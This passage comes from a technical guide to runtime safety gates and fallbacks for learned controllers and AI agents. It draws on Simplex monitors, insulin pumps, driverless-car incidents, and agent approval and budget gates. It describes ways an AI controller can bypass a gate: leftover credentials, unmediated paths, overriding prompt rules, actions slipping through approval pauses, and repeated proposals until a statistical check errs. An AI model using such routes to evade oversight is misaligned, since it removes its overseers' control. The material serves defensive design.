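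$$50(n - r) \ge L + 75 + 825 = L + 900.$$

This is the rule that requires 88 servers at a load of 3,500. (Above a load of 5,100, the requirement stays at 120 servers.)

Suppose the monitor instead waits until the invariant breaks. With 88 servers and load rising at its fastest, load passes the capacity of 4,400 after 180 seconds. The monitor detects this at the next decision, 15 seconds later, and new servers may take another 165 seconds to start. By then load may have reached 5,300, so about one request in six goes unanswered. Under the Simplex rule, the baseline would have ordered its first servers three minutes earlier.

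Checking whether the current state is in *R* is also too weak, because one large removal could take a fleet of 100 servers out of *R*.

### How far ahead the monitor must look

Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction step in one of their two test systems, a rod that a neural network balanced on the end of a rotating arm. They approximated the recoverable region by an ellipsoid, the set of states where

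$$x^{T} P x < 1.$$

Here *x* contains two angles and two speeds, and the matrix *P* was computed to make the ellipsoid as large as possible within the true region. The monitor calculated this number every 2 milliseconds and switched to the safe controller when it reached 1. When someone pushed the rod hard, the rod began to lose its balance under the network's control, and the safe controller recovered it.

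Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires checking the predicted next state, because one bad command could carry the rod out of the true region. They skipped this check because computing time was short, the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true region, and the problem never occurred in their tests. Their system therefore lacks the guarantee, though it may be good enough for a laboratory rig.

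A prediction can also be too short. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, tested this with a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 meter of its path. They injected faults into its untrusted controller and varied how far ahead the monitor predicted. The physical robot ran under nine conditions, combining three choices of baseline with three curves:

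| Prediction | Largest distance from the path | Conditions that broke the 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 11.4 m | 9 of 9 |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 2.3 m | 9 of 9 |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 1.1 m | 2 of 9 |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.7 m | 0 of 9 |

A one-step prediction had been enough in all 4,000 runs of a simulation that used the same equations as the safety proof. The proof was valid for those equations, but they left out effects such as wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond. Jäger and colleagues found the 15-step prediction by trial and error, so it is a margin measured on one robot rather than a proven guarantee.

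The recoverable region can also change after engineers calculate it. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that physical damage can change how a system responds, so that the original design no longer works. The fleet has a milder version of this problem, since a monitor that relies on an old startup time will switch too late. The gate should therefore measure startup times continually and update the region when they change.

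### Newer designs that intervene less

Engineers usually calculate a region smaller than the true one, which is safe but makes the monitor interrupt a good controller more often than necessary. Maderbacher and colleagues reduce these interruptions by enlarging the region while the system runs. When an action would lead to a state outside the known region, their software tries to prove that the baseline could recover from there. If the proof succeeds, the software adds that state and its surroundings to the region. If it fails, the software searches for a short series of commands that leads back into the region and adds them to the baseline.

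In tests on a simulated pair of water tanks, the number of new proofs generally fell over time with the enlarged region. One controller kept pumping in water at a constant high rate. It soon needed no new proofs, but control then switched rapidly between it and the baseline while the tanks were nearly full, because enlarging the region does not stop a controller from constantly driving the system to its edge.

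Jäger and colleagues gave the monitor two baselines, a slow one that could recover from more positions and a fast one that recovered sooner. In simulation, this let the untrusted controller keep control until the robot was on average 0.44 m from the path, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m when the monitor had only one baseline. The gain was small, and using two baselines added a new way to fail. With a ten-step prediction, only two conditions broke the limit, and both used the pair of baselines. The violations happened when the monitor switched directly to the fast one.

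The same design then supervised a neural network trained to drive the robot by imitating a person. With a 12-step prediction, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path in three runs on an urban course. The baseline took control about once per run, for about a second at most. In the earlier tests on the physical robot, the monitor's decisions took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, within a 50 ms control period.

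Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, reduce unnecessary stops by letting the learned driving system and its safety monitor share information. In a simulator, they made the learned system miss a parked obstacle. Without a monitor, the car hit the obstacle in all ten runs. With an older Simplex design, which detects obstacles by laser and brakes, the car never hit it. But the older design also braked for obstacles in the next lane, so the car finished its route in only one of ten runs. When the monitor used the learned system's lane markings to judge whether an obstacle was in the way, the car finished in seven of ten.

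Safety monitors are normally not allowed to use untrusted outputs. Bansal and colleagues prove that a monitor can use one and keep its original guarantee, which covers only faults in obstacle detection, if the output does not feed into the function being checked. Lane detection meets this condition, but a program that prepares the images for obstacle detection would not, because one fault in it could cause errors in both the monitor and obstacle detection.

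The new design is riskier than the older design if lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. If every fault has an even chance of spreading to each part that depends on it, the chance of an unsafe result is 50% with the older design, 62.5% with shared lane markings and 75% with no monitor. The proof and tests also assume that obstacles stand still and sensors work.

In a separate simulator, the monitor gave the driving software the missed obstacle's location and let it plan again before braking. The car then finished in 29 of 39 runs. A gate that includes the violated limit in each refusal can likewise allow one more proposal before it switches to the baseline.

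### Choosing what to fall back to

| Baseline | Works well when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed setting | One setting is safe in all conditions | Usually wasteful |
| Old rule-based controller | It has a long operating record and its sensors still work | A bad reading can mislead it too |
| Safe stop | Standing still is harmless | Stopping can block or endanger others |
| Human takeover | There is time to understand the problem | People may be slow, busy or missing information |

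The fleet's baseline so far has been a rule that orders servers as load rises. A fixed setting of 120 servers is simpler still, since it covers the highest possible load and needs no readings once they are running. It costs 120/88 − 1 = 36% more than running 88. If the fallback is active 5% of the time, the average number of servers is

$$0.95 \times 88 + 0.05 \times 120 = 89.6,$$

which is only 1.8% more than 88. An expensive baseline is therefore affordable if the system rarely needs it. Five percent of a week is about eight hours, and false alarms count toward it as much as real faults. The fixed setting also takes up to 165 seconds to reach after the order, so it doesn't allow the gate to switch any later.

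Human takeover cannot be the fleet's only fallback. With 88 servers running and load rising, somebody would have to order more within 15 seconds, when the next decision is due. People can take minutes just to recognize a problem, as the crew on the flight before the Lion Air crash did. It is better for an automatic baseline to make the system safe first, so that a person has time to find the cause.

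### Handing control over and back

Switching suddenly from the controller to the baseline can cause problems. If the controller holds a valve 70% open and the baseline would choose 40%, jumping between them may send a shock through the pipes. One remedy is to blend the two commands, gradually shifting the weight from the controller to the baseline. Jäger and colleagues note that such a blend is hard to prove safe because the commands can cancel each other. For example, if the controller steers left around an obstacle and the baseline steers right, the average of the two steers straight into it.

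It is usually simpler to start the baseline from the current setting and let it move toward its own setting at a limited speed. The calculation of the recoverable region must then include this slower start. In the fleet, the baseline's orders need no smoothing. The return does need it, and going from 120 servers to 88 at six removals a minute takes more than five minutes.

Returning control to the controller also needs a stricter threshold than switching to the baseline. Suppose the fleet is running 88 servers and load fluctuates between 3,500 and 3,510. At 3,510 the fleet needs 89 servers, so the baseline takes over and orders one. At 3,500 the controller regains control and removes a server. Control could switch at every decision, and each switch costs money and makes the system harder to understand.

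In their rod experiment, Nesti and colleagues switched to the safe controller when $x^{T}Px$ reached 1 and let the network resume only once it had fallen below 0.1. Because this value grows with the square of the distance from the center, the rod had to return to within about a third of the distance from the center to the edge. Engineers call this gap between thresholds *hysteresis*. In Jäger and colleagues' robot simulations, changing the size of the gap made no systematic difference, probably because their region had ample room around the return point.

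Another method is to keep the baseline in control for a minimum time. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that two controllers can each be stable alone and still make a system unstable if it switches between them too quickly. The fleet needs both methods. If the gate only required six spare servers before returning control, the controller could immediately remove all six and bring the fleet back to the edge of its safe range. A ten-minute minimum limits this to six fallbacks an hour, so a person can investigate before it becomes a pattern.

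Whether control may return automatically depends on why it was lost. If a sensor stopped reporting and now works again, the controller was not at fault and can resume. Auto GCAS, which steers fighter aircraft away from the ground, gives control back to the pilot once the danger has passed. If the controller itself proposed something dangerous, a healthy system state is no evidence that its next proposal will be safe. The second system that Nesti and colleagues tested, a small rover, slows down as it nears an obstacle and stops if it gets too close. A person must then acknowledge the stop before the neural network can drive again. The controller should never be able to restore its own authority, but a practical rule for the fleet is to let control return automatically after missing data and to require a person to restore it after a dangerous proposal or a third fallback in one day.

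### Google's data-center cooling

Google used several of these safeguards when it let an AI system control the cooling of its data centers. At first the system only made recommendations, but operators found these took too much effort to carry out (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). In the automatic version, neural networks read thousands of sensors every five minutes and predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature.

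The system discarded any action in which it had low confidence, then checked the best remaining action against constraints that the operators had set. When the instruction reached the data center, the local control system checked it against its own constraints. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the existing rules would take over smoothly. The system also switched automatically to a neutral state if the AI violated a safety constraint. Because this switch happens after a violation, it is safe only if the constraints leave enough time to recover before equipment overheats.

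Energy savings rose from about 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later, even though Google had deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range. These savings were measured against the plants' performance before AI control, so other changes over time may have affected the figures. Savings were smaller in the 2022 trials in commercial buildings, which alternated controllers daily, but the plants were different.

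Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards but don't report removing any of them to measure its effect. They also don't report how often the system fell back. The results are good evidence that a guarded controller can save energy in a working data center, but they can't show which safeguards mattered.

### Holding a learner close to the baseline

Instead of switching between controller and baseline, a gate can limit how much worse the controller may do than the baseline would have done. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, propose a rule that must hold at every step of every run, including the first runs of training. If $J_h$ is the learner's total cost after *h* steps and $J_h^{\dagger}$ is what the baseline's total would have been in the same conditions, the rule is

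$$J_h \le (1+\lambda)\,J_h^{\dagger} + h\,b.$$

The designer chooses λ, the permitted extra cost as a share of the baseline's cost, and *b*, a fixed allowance per step. The resulting limit is stricter than a limit on average cost, which would allow a disastrous run if enough others went well.

The difficulty is that the baseline is not running, so nobody can observe its cost. The method therefore limits how far the learner's action may differ from the one the baseline would choose in the same state. Let *D* be the current allowance and Γ the most that one unit of difference could add to cost over the rest of the run. The gate replaces the learner's proposal with the nearest action *a* that satisfies

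$$\Gamma\,\lVert a - a^{\dagger} \rVert \le D,$$

where $a^{\dagger}$ is the baseline's action. At each step, *D* grows by λε + *b*, where ε is the lowest possible cost of a step, and shrinks by whatever the last action used.

Suppose λ = 2, *b* = 2 and ε = 1, so the allowance grows by 4 per step, and Γ stays at 8. The first action may differ from the baseline's by up to 4/8 = 0.5 units. If it differs by only 0.25 units, it uses 2 of the allowance, and the next allowance is 4 − 2 + 4 = 6, which permits a difference of up to 0.75 units. The full method can also enlarge the allowance when the observed costs justify it.

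The guarantee holds only if the designer knows the lowest possible cost and upper bounds on how strongly costs and future states respond to a change in the action or the current state. The baseline must also respond smoothly to its inputs, and the designer must know a bound on how far a small disturbance can spread while the baseline is in charge. Overestimating these bounds is safe but leaves the learner less freedom. These assumptions are plausible for temperatures and power use, but not for an agent that deletes files, where changing one character can make a harmless command disastrous.

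Yang and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of data-center scheduling, using records of renewable power and computing demand. The baseline kept delays low, while the learner also tried to reduce carbon emissions and raise revenue. The method never broke the rule, but ordinary reinforcement learning and a version that limited only the average cost both did. The method earned less reward than unrestricted learning, and part of that gap remains no matter how long the learner trains, because some of the best actions are too far from the baseline's.

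The bound can still permit large losses. With λ = 2 and *b* = 2, the learner's loss may be three times the baseline's plus 2 per step. Unused allowance also accumulates, so a learner that has followed the baseline for a long time could use it all on one large deviation. If the baseline fails, the rule allows the learner to fail too. The method therefore works best inside fixed limits on size and capacity, where it controls losses that are tolerable in small amounts.

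### Automated insulin dosing

In automated insulin dosing, the baseline is a treatment that people with type 1 diabetes already use, a pump that delivers insulin on a preset schedule. An automated system adds a glucose sensor and a program that adjusts the pump, typically every five minutes. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death within hours, and nobody can take back a dose once the pump has delivered it.

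OpenAPS, an open-source design, limits the size and duration of each command. By default, the delivery rate may not exceed the lowest of three values: a maximum set by the user, three times the day's highest preset rate, and four times the current preset rate. Each command lasts 30 minutes. If the program crashes or loses its connection, the command expires and the pump returns to the preset schedule without needing a message or a working controller. SOL's default predictions expire for a similar reason.

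The cap and the expiry time together limit the damage from one wrong command. With a constant preset rate of 1 unit an hour, the cap is at most 3 units an hour, so an uncancelled command can add at most (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1 unit of insulin before it expires.

Control-IQ, a commercial insulin delivery system, returns to the preset rate after 20 minutes without a glucose reading. Stopping insulin completely would be dangerous over several hours, and so would continuing an unusually high dose. The preset rate avoids both extremes, but it may still be too high if glucose was falling quickly when the readings stopped, so the patient also needs an alarm.

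The International Diabetes Closed Loop trial, published in 2019, compared Control-IQ with an ordinary pump and sensor in 168 people over six months. The share of time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the comparison group. The CREATE trial, published in 2022, tested an open-source system based on the OpenAPS algorithm in 97 people. After 24 weeks, the difference in time in range between the groups was 14 percentage points. Neither trial recorded any severe low blood sugar. One person using Control-IQ developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, after a problem with the pump.

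These trials tested complete systems, including the sensor, algorithm, safeguards and patient training. They show that automated dosing can work well with its guardrails in place, but not how much the dose caps or the return to preset delivery contributed. They were also too small to measure rare harms. None of the 112 people who used Control-IQ had a severe episode, but the true six-month risk could still be as high as 2.6%, at 95% confidence.

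### When the fallback itself does harm

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which braked, struck her and stopped. The car's software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and carried out the planned response, pulling over out of traffic. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to about 7 miles per hour. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software so that they would remain stopped after a similar crash.

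Pulling over is a reasonable fallback after a minor side impact, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash. It was the wrong response here because the software had incorrectly identified what had happened. The Simplex argument holds only if the monitor's estimate of the system's state is correct. When the estimate is wrong, a fallback that would be safe in the estimated state may be dangerous in the real one.

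A designer should therefore ask which response is safe in every situation consistent with the evidence. After a collision, a car needs much stronger evidence to move than to stay still, because someone could be under or near it. Staying still can also be dangerous, for example on a railway crossing. The car could stay still by default and move only when separate sensors confirm that the way is clear or a person who has seen the camera images approves.

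Wan and colleagues include the risk of a bad fallback in their safety bound. If $\alpha_t$ is the risk that the gate's permitted actions at step *t* include an unsafe one, and η the risk that the safety analysis behind the fallback is wrong, then

$$P(\text{violation}) \le \sum_t \alpha_t + \eta.$$

Stricter checks on the controller reduce only the first term. If η is 1%, even a perfect gate can't bring this bound below 1%. A fallback therefore needs its own tests, especially with wrong sensor readings and after the kinds of accident that would trigger it.

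### When many units fall back together

A fallback that is safe for one machine can still cause harm when hundreds use it at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send requests to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the surge in requests created a backlog. Some cars stopped while they waited, which added to the congestion, and the company paused its service.

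A made-up example shows how such a backlog can build. Suppose 500 cars each request help once every 100 minutes, and a staff member takes one minute to answer. That makes five requests a minute, so 20 staff are more than enough. In a power cut, each car requests help after every five minutes of driving. The staff can still answer only 20 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer once every 500/20 = 25 minutes. It drives for five of those minutes and waits for the other 20, so on average 400 of the 500 cars are standing still.

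Testing one car would not reveal this problem, since a single car would get its answer within a minute. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark signals more decisively. This reduces the demand for staff but gives the cars more authority in unusual conditions. An operator could also send out fewer cars when a shared fault begins, or have waiting cars pull out of traffic if they can safely do so.

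Copies of the same software can also fail together, even without a shared event like a power cut. *GURU* (2026) notes that in nuclear control systems, the main concern about simultaneous failures is a fault present in every copy of the software. The established defense is to use different designs. A baseline should therefore not be a second copy of the controller or depend on the same prediction model, because one fault could disable both.

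Baselines can also compete for shared resources. Suppose 40 services, each with a fleet like the example's, share one monitoring system and one pool of 500 spare servers. If monitoring fails, each baseline tries to grow its fleet from 88 servers to 120, so together they request 40 × 32 = 1,280 more. The pool can supply fewer than half of these, even though each baseline would pass a test on its own. The operator can keep more servers in reserve, supply the most important services first, or give the services separate monitoring systems so that fewer fall back at once.

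## Building a gate that cannot be skipped or worn down

The limits, data checks and fallbacks described so far protect a system only if every action passes through the gate. A controller can bypass the gate through a path that nobody closed, or keep making proposals until a faulty check lets a bad one through. The designer has to prevent both and decide in advance what happens when the gate itself breaks.

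### Closing every other path

A gate has to meet the three conditions that Anderson's panel set for a reference monitor in 1972: every action passes through it, the controller can't alter it, and it is simple enough to verify. Security engineers call the first condition *complete mediation*, a principle that *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) takes from a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. Mediation is complete only if the controller has no other way to act. If the server controller also holds the cloud provider's password, it can bypass the gate.

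The most practical remedy is to take away the controller's credentials. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a design for cloud services in which agents hold no standing access and every interface that can change the infrastructure accepts only the gate's credentials, so a controller that calls the provider directly gets an error. A gate that covered only the PocketOS agent's listed tools might not have stopped the deletion, because Railway's API would have accepted the token from anyone who had it.

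A designer can easily miss a path that bypasses the gate. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes an operating system with a built-in gate for AI agents, first claimed that all 123 paths to an action went through the gate, but later withdrew the claim and disclosed six paths that did not. A designer should therefore list the paths and test each one, including old scripts and emergency accounts.

The gate must also be outside the controller. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains that a rule in a prompt can't serve as a gate because the model receives the rule in the same input as the untrusted data the rule is meant to control, so the data can override it. A second language model that judges the first has a milder form of this weakness, because it reads text that the first can shape. Ordinary code that compares a number with a limit doesn't have this weakness.

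### An order for the checks

For an order to remove six servers from the fleet, the gate could run its checks like this:

| Step | Check | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Form and sender | The order has a valid type and number and comes from a registered controller. |
| 2 | Scope | All six servers belong to this fleet, and the order respects the one-zone rule. |
| 3 | Data | The load reading is complete, plausible and recent. |
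| 4 | Size | Enough servers remain for the fallback to work, given the reading's age. |
| 5 | Rate and budget | Six removals fit within what is left, and the gate reserves them. |
| 6 | Approval | An operator agrees, if the order is large enough to need one. |
| 7 | Final test | The size condition still holds when the order takes effect. |

The fast checks come first, so malformed orders never reach the slower ones. The data check has to come before the size check because the size limit depends on the load reading. The budget check comes late because it reserves part of the budget, and orders that later failed another check could otherwise drain it. It still comes before approval, so that two orders waiting for the same operator can't both reserve the same six removals. The reservation should expire if the operator doesn't answer.

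If the gate shrinks an order, it should run the checks again on the smaller one. Reducing a valve's opening to respect a temperature limit, for example, may break a pressure limit that the original setting met.

*Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) presents a gate for language-model agents that repair online services by restarting parts of them. The gate checks that each action is permitted, stays within rate limits and doesn't conflict with other repairs. It also checks whether it can undo the action, and requires emergency approval for irreversible ones. When the gate refuses a plan, it names the rule that the plan broke, and the agent may try three times. In 90 test incidents, the agent corrected every refused plan within those tries.

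### Counters that several controllers share

The gate should keep its counters and budgets in its own storage, where the controller can't change them. When several controllers act on one system, they also need to share the counts.

Suppose two controllers manage the fleet, each with its own gate. Both gates read 100 running servers and a floor of 88, and each receives an order to remove eight. Each gate calculates that 92 will remain and approves. The fleet ends up with 84 servers, which can handle 4,200 requests per second, but load may reach 4,400 before replacements start. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that separate checks can't protect a shared budget, however many there are, because none of them includes the total.

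The paper gives two fixes. Fixed quotas, such as six removals for each controller, need no communication, but one controller can't borrow what the other leaves unused. They also go out of date in this fleet, since at a load of 4,000 only two removals are safe in total. A single ledger that every order must pass avoids both problems, provided it checks and reserves in one step:

```
with the ledger locked:
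    if spent + reserved + cost > budget:
        refuse
    reserved = reserved + cost
    save the reservation to disk
carry out the action
if the action certainly never started:
    release the reservation
else:
    count the cost as spent
```

Without the lock, two orders can be checked against the same total before the ledger records either. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running AI agents, distinguishes a quick preliminary check, which holds no quota, from a reservation, which does. If a reply from the provider gets lost, it is unclear whether the servers are gone. *Agent libOS* counts such outcomes at the maximum when it has no better measurement, which is the safe assumption for removals.

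Reserving the most each agent might use can leave much of a budget idle. *Token Budgets* (2026) describes a test with a budget of 60 units and three AI agents that each need to reserve 31. Only one reservation fits, so the other two agents can't proceed while it is held, even if the first uses far less than 31.

The ledger adds little delay. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) measured 2.6 microseconds for a typical reservation held in memory on one machine. Writing to disk so that the ledger survives a crash takes longer, as does coordinating a ledger across several machines. Even a tenth of a second would be no problem for a fleet that makes a decision every 15 seconds.

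Some conflicts don't involve totals, such as when one controller restarts a service while another moves its traffic. Bindschaedler's gate locks the services that each plan will act on. Plans for different services can run at the same time, and the gate takes locks in a fixed order so that two plans never wait for each other forever.

### Keeping an approval valid until the action runs

An approved action can become unsafe before it runs, as in the DynamoDB outage. Checking the safety condition in the same step that makes the change prevents this, but some approvals, such as those a person gives, have to come earlier. The gate must then tie each of these approvals to exactly what was approved.

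*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a company's design for a gate that agents can't skip. The gate signs an approval that contains fingerprints of the exact action and the system's state, along with the version of the rules. The approval expires, and the tool that carries out the action won't run without it. An agent therefore can't get approval for one email and send another. Each approval also works only once. When 64 programs on one machine submitted the same action a million times in total, it never ran twice.

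Fatmi's gate refuses an approval after any change to the recorded state, and Zheng and colleagues found that such broad conditions block many harmless actions. The state fingerprint should therefore cover only the facts that matter for safety. Fatmi also reports that no attempt to bypass the gate succeeded, yet puts the gate's coverage of actions in normal operation at 99.93%. By the paper's definition, about 7 in 10,000 attempts ran without a valid approval. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test program deliberately introduced, but this doesn't explain why any of these attempts ran.

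An approval step is also of little use if other actions run during the wait. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used toolkits for building AI agents, five of which can pause for approval before an action. In all five, a second action in the same step ran during the pause, so a person who then clicked "reject" was too late to stop it. Khan also found toolkits that repeated an action after resuming, or completed one after reporting that they had cancelled it. When language models drove the unmodified toolkits, actions escaped in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the fault rarely has a chance to appear in everyday use.

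Khan's fix is a separate gate that holds every effect until someone decides whether to allow it. It blocked all the violations in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change. The gate's core is small enough that Khan could prove properties of a model of it. Khan then compared the model with the running program over 12 million operations and found no differences. This is strong evidence that the core has those properties, but the guarantee still depends on every action going through the gate.

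A gate can crash after approving an action but before recording the result. If it restarts and repeats an order to remove six servers, 12 are removed in total. Bindschaedler's gate therefore logs the start of each plan, each completed action and the outcome, and reads the log after a crash to finish or reverse what was under way. If the crash comes after an action but before its log entry, giving every order a unique number, which the provider also checks, prevents the action from being repeated.

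### When the gate itself fails

A gate that stops working can refuse everything (*fail closed*) or let everything through (*fail open*). Google's Service Control, which checks requests to Google's cloud services against policies and quotas, failed closed on June 12, 2025, after receiving a policy with blank fields. According to Google's report, which Willison (2025) quotes, the policy reached every region within seconds and the program crashed repeatedly worldwide. Google had released the faulty code region by region, but no policy during that rollout had triggered the fault. In the part of the report that Ventrata reproduces, Google promised to make Service Control fail open.

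Failing open is reasonable for a quota check, since most customers' requests are harmless and blocking them all is very disruptive, but it is less reasonable for a check on whether an action is safe. Failing open can also go wrong slowly. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* reproduces another Google report, from July 2025, about a network whose control system lost contact with part of itself. The network kept running, as designed, but its layout changed before contact was restored. The control system's map of the network became outdated, and traffic was lost.

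When an autonomous controller's gate fails, it is usually better to refuse everything except a few safety actions prepared in advance. Suppose the gate fails when 88 servers are running and load is 3,500. Refusing everything means load can pass capacity after 180 seconds, while allowing everything means the controller can remove 30 servers. The designer can instead give the baseline separate credentials that only allow it to add servers, up to the ceiling of 120. At worst, someone misuses these credentials and the fleet runs 32 more servers than it needs. The controller still could not remove any servers by crashing the gate.

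The list of safety actions should be short, because each one is a way around the gate. Some systems need none. An agent that drafts and sends business emails can usually wait until someone repairs the gate, so refusing all its actions is the right response.

A monitor must also detect when the gate has failed. Crashes are easy to detect, but a gate can also keep running and give wrong answers. During the October 2025 outage, AWS customers couldn't open support cases because a system that holds account information was giving invalid answers. AWS had designed its support site to bypass that system when it failed to respond, but invalid answers didn't trigger the bypass. The monitor should therefore send the gate test orders with known correct answers. If the gate approves a test order to remove 90 servers, or refuses one to add a single server under a rising load, the monitor should treat the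 gate as broken.

### How repeated proposals wear a gate down

Some checks are statistical. A gate may use a learned model or a simulation to estimate whether an action is safe, and the estimate is sometimes wrong. Suppose such a check wrongly approves a bad action 5% of the time. If a controller makes ten bad proposals in turn, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

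$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

If a check has a 5% error rate and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly approves at least one of 50 unsafe proposals is 92%. Wan and colleagues point out that this can happen without malicious intent. Many planners generate several candidates and use the first that passes, and language-model agents routinely try again after a refusal. Bindschaedler allows three tries, which would still raise a 5% error rate to 14% if the check were statistical and its errors independent.

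The chance of at least one error in ten tries depends on how the check's errors are correlated. It stays at 5% if the check makes the same mistake on every proposal, and rises to 10 × 5% = 50%, the worst case, if its errors never coincide. A designer rarely knows which case applies.

The gate can avoid this by working out the whole set of permitted actions before it looks at any proposal. The 5% must then be the chance that the set contains any bad action. For the fleet, the gate reads the load, calculates that removing up to 12 servers is viable, and accepts any order within that range. If the reading is wrong, the range may be wrong too, but it stays the same even if the controller submits ten proposals.

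Wan and colleagues prove that the probability that the gate's set contains a bad action is the right quantity to control. The gate allows only actions from this set, so a bad action can run only if the set contains one. The worst possible controller picks a bad action whenever there is one, so it succeeds exactly as often as the set contains one. Replacing the controller with a newer or more capable one therefore can't raise the probability of a bad action above this limit.

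The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The controller has no path around the gate.
- Nothing the controller reports can loosen the set. A rule that skips a check when the model says it is confident, for example, would let the model skip every check.
- The fallback works when no action is permitted.
- There is only one gate, since the proof doesn't cover several gates on separate paths.

The risk also accumulates over time. The fleet makes 5,760 decisions a day, so if each set carries a risk of one in 1,000, the bound is useless well before the day ends. If the gate takes a new, noisy reading after each refusal and recalculates the set, the retry problem returns. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed calculation for the set, with all the statistical risk in one estimate of the system's state that holds for the whole period. That estimate must also cover all five zones jointly.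 If each zone's load estimate is right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all five are right only $0.95^5$, or about 77%, of the time.

Nobody can calculate the full set of safe shell commands or safe emails in advance. For these actions, the gate can limit the number of tries and make each check stricter. If each check has a 0.5% chance of letting an unsafe action through, the chance that at least one gets through in ten tries is at most 5%, even if the errors are correlated. Stricter checks also refuse more safe actions.

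### A governor for an edge network

Ahmad, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomy in Check*, built a gate of this kind for a small network that carries some urgent traffic. Their main example is a hospital ward, where patient alarms share the network with routine data. A planner, which can be a set of rules or a language model, watches for attacks and proposes a response. A "governor" checks the proposal. A separate program, the only one that can change the network's rules, verifies the governor's signature before carrying out the proposal.

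The planner can choose from six responses, each with an impact score: monitor (0), ask a person (0), return to an earlier approved state (1), limit the rate of some traffic (2), send traffic for closer inspection (3), or isolate non-critical devices (4). The governor runs five checks. The last column shows how often each one rejected a proposal in a normal run with a language model.

| Check | Example of what it refuses | Refusals |
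|---|---|---|
| Valid form | A rate limit of zero | 19 |
| Protected traffic | Slowing a device that sends alarms | 5 |
| Spare capacity | Leaving too little bandwidth for alarms | 0 |
| Cooldown | Changing the same target twice within half a second | 0 |
| Proportion | Isolating devices on weak evidence | 14 |

The proportion check allows a response only if its impact is no greater than

$$\max\bigl(1,\ 4s \cdot c(u)\bigr),$$

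where *s* is the apparent severity of the attack and *u* is the uncertainty of the data, from 0 to 1. The factor *c*(*u*) is 1 while uncertainty is at most 0.5, then falls in a straight line to 0 at *u* = 1. At severity 1 this gives:

| Uncertainty *u* | *c*(*u*) | Highest impact allowed | Strongest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 1 | 4 | Isolate devices |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 3.2 | Send for inspection |
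| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1, because 0.8 is below the minimum | Return to an earlier state |

Because the minimum is 1, this check never blocks monitoring, a call for help or a return to an approved state, however poor the data are. The prepared safety actions for a failed gate follow the same principle. But attackers could exploit the rule by silencing devices. When the researchers silenced two of the three devices, uncertainty rose to 0.6, which alone would rule out isolation in a severe attack. They didn't observe this because the severity reading stayed low in their test, but it follows from the formula.

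In the normal run, the governor refused 38 of the model's 51 proposals. Half of the refusals were for malformed commands. The model was small (Llama 3.1 8B), and a stronger one would probably make fewer such errors. In another test, a program sent 300 changes at twice the rate the cooldown allows, and the governor refused 149, about half, as expected. The governor made 99% of its decisions in less than 0.13 milliseconds, even during attacks. A new rule still took 2.6 milliseconds on average to take effect, and some attack traffic got through in that time.

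These figures show that the governor filters proposals quickly, but not that it prevented harm. In normal runs with a rule-based planner, alarms were due every 100 milliseconds and arrived about as regularly with the governor as without it. In 99% of cases, the extra delay was at most 7.27 milliseconds with the governor and 7.02 without it. No alarm went missing in either case. Ahmad and colleagues didn't judge which of the 38 refused proposals would have done damage, so the number of false refusals is unknown. The prototype had one governor, and they leave open how several would share their cooldowns.

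### Undo as the last step

Some bad actions will pass every check. The gate can limit the damage by saving the system's state before each action, monitoring the results for a set time, and reversing the action if things get worse.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to language-model agents that repair cloud services. Before a repair, the system saves the current state and calculates a severity score from alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. The agent then runs at most 20 commands, and no other agent may change anything during that time. If the final score is no higher than the starting score, the changes stay. Otherwise, a separate program undoes them in reverse order. In one of the paper's examples, moving work off a faulty machine raises the score from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9, so the repair stays. In another, installing a faulty program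 version raises the score from 15 to 24 and then 30, and undoing the installation returns it to 15.

The paper proves that the score between repairs never exceeds its starting value, provided that undo restores the old state exactly. Customers still experience the 18 and the 30 during a repair, so the limits on single actions remain necessary.

Using the model GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems in one benchmark and 9 of 18 in another. Chen and colleagues repeated the first benchmark with parts of the method switched off:

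| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Undo, then retry | 9 of 13 | 812 s |
| Retry without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 s |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 s |

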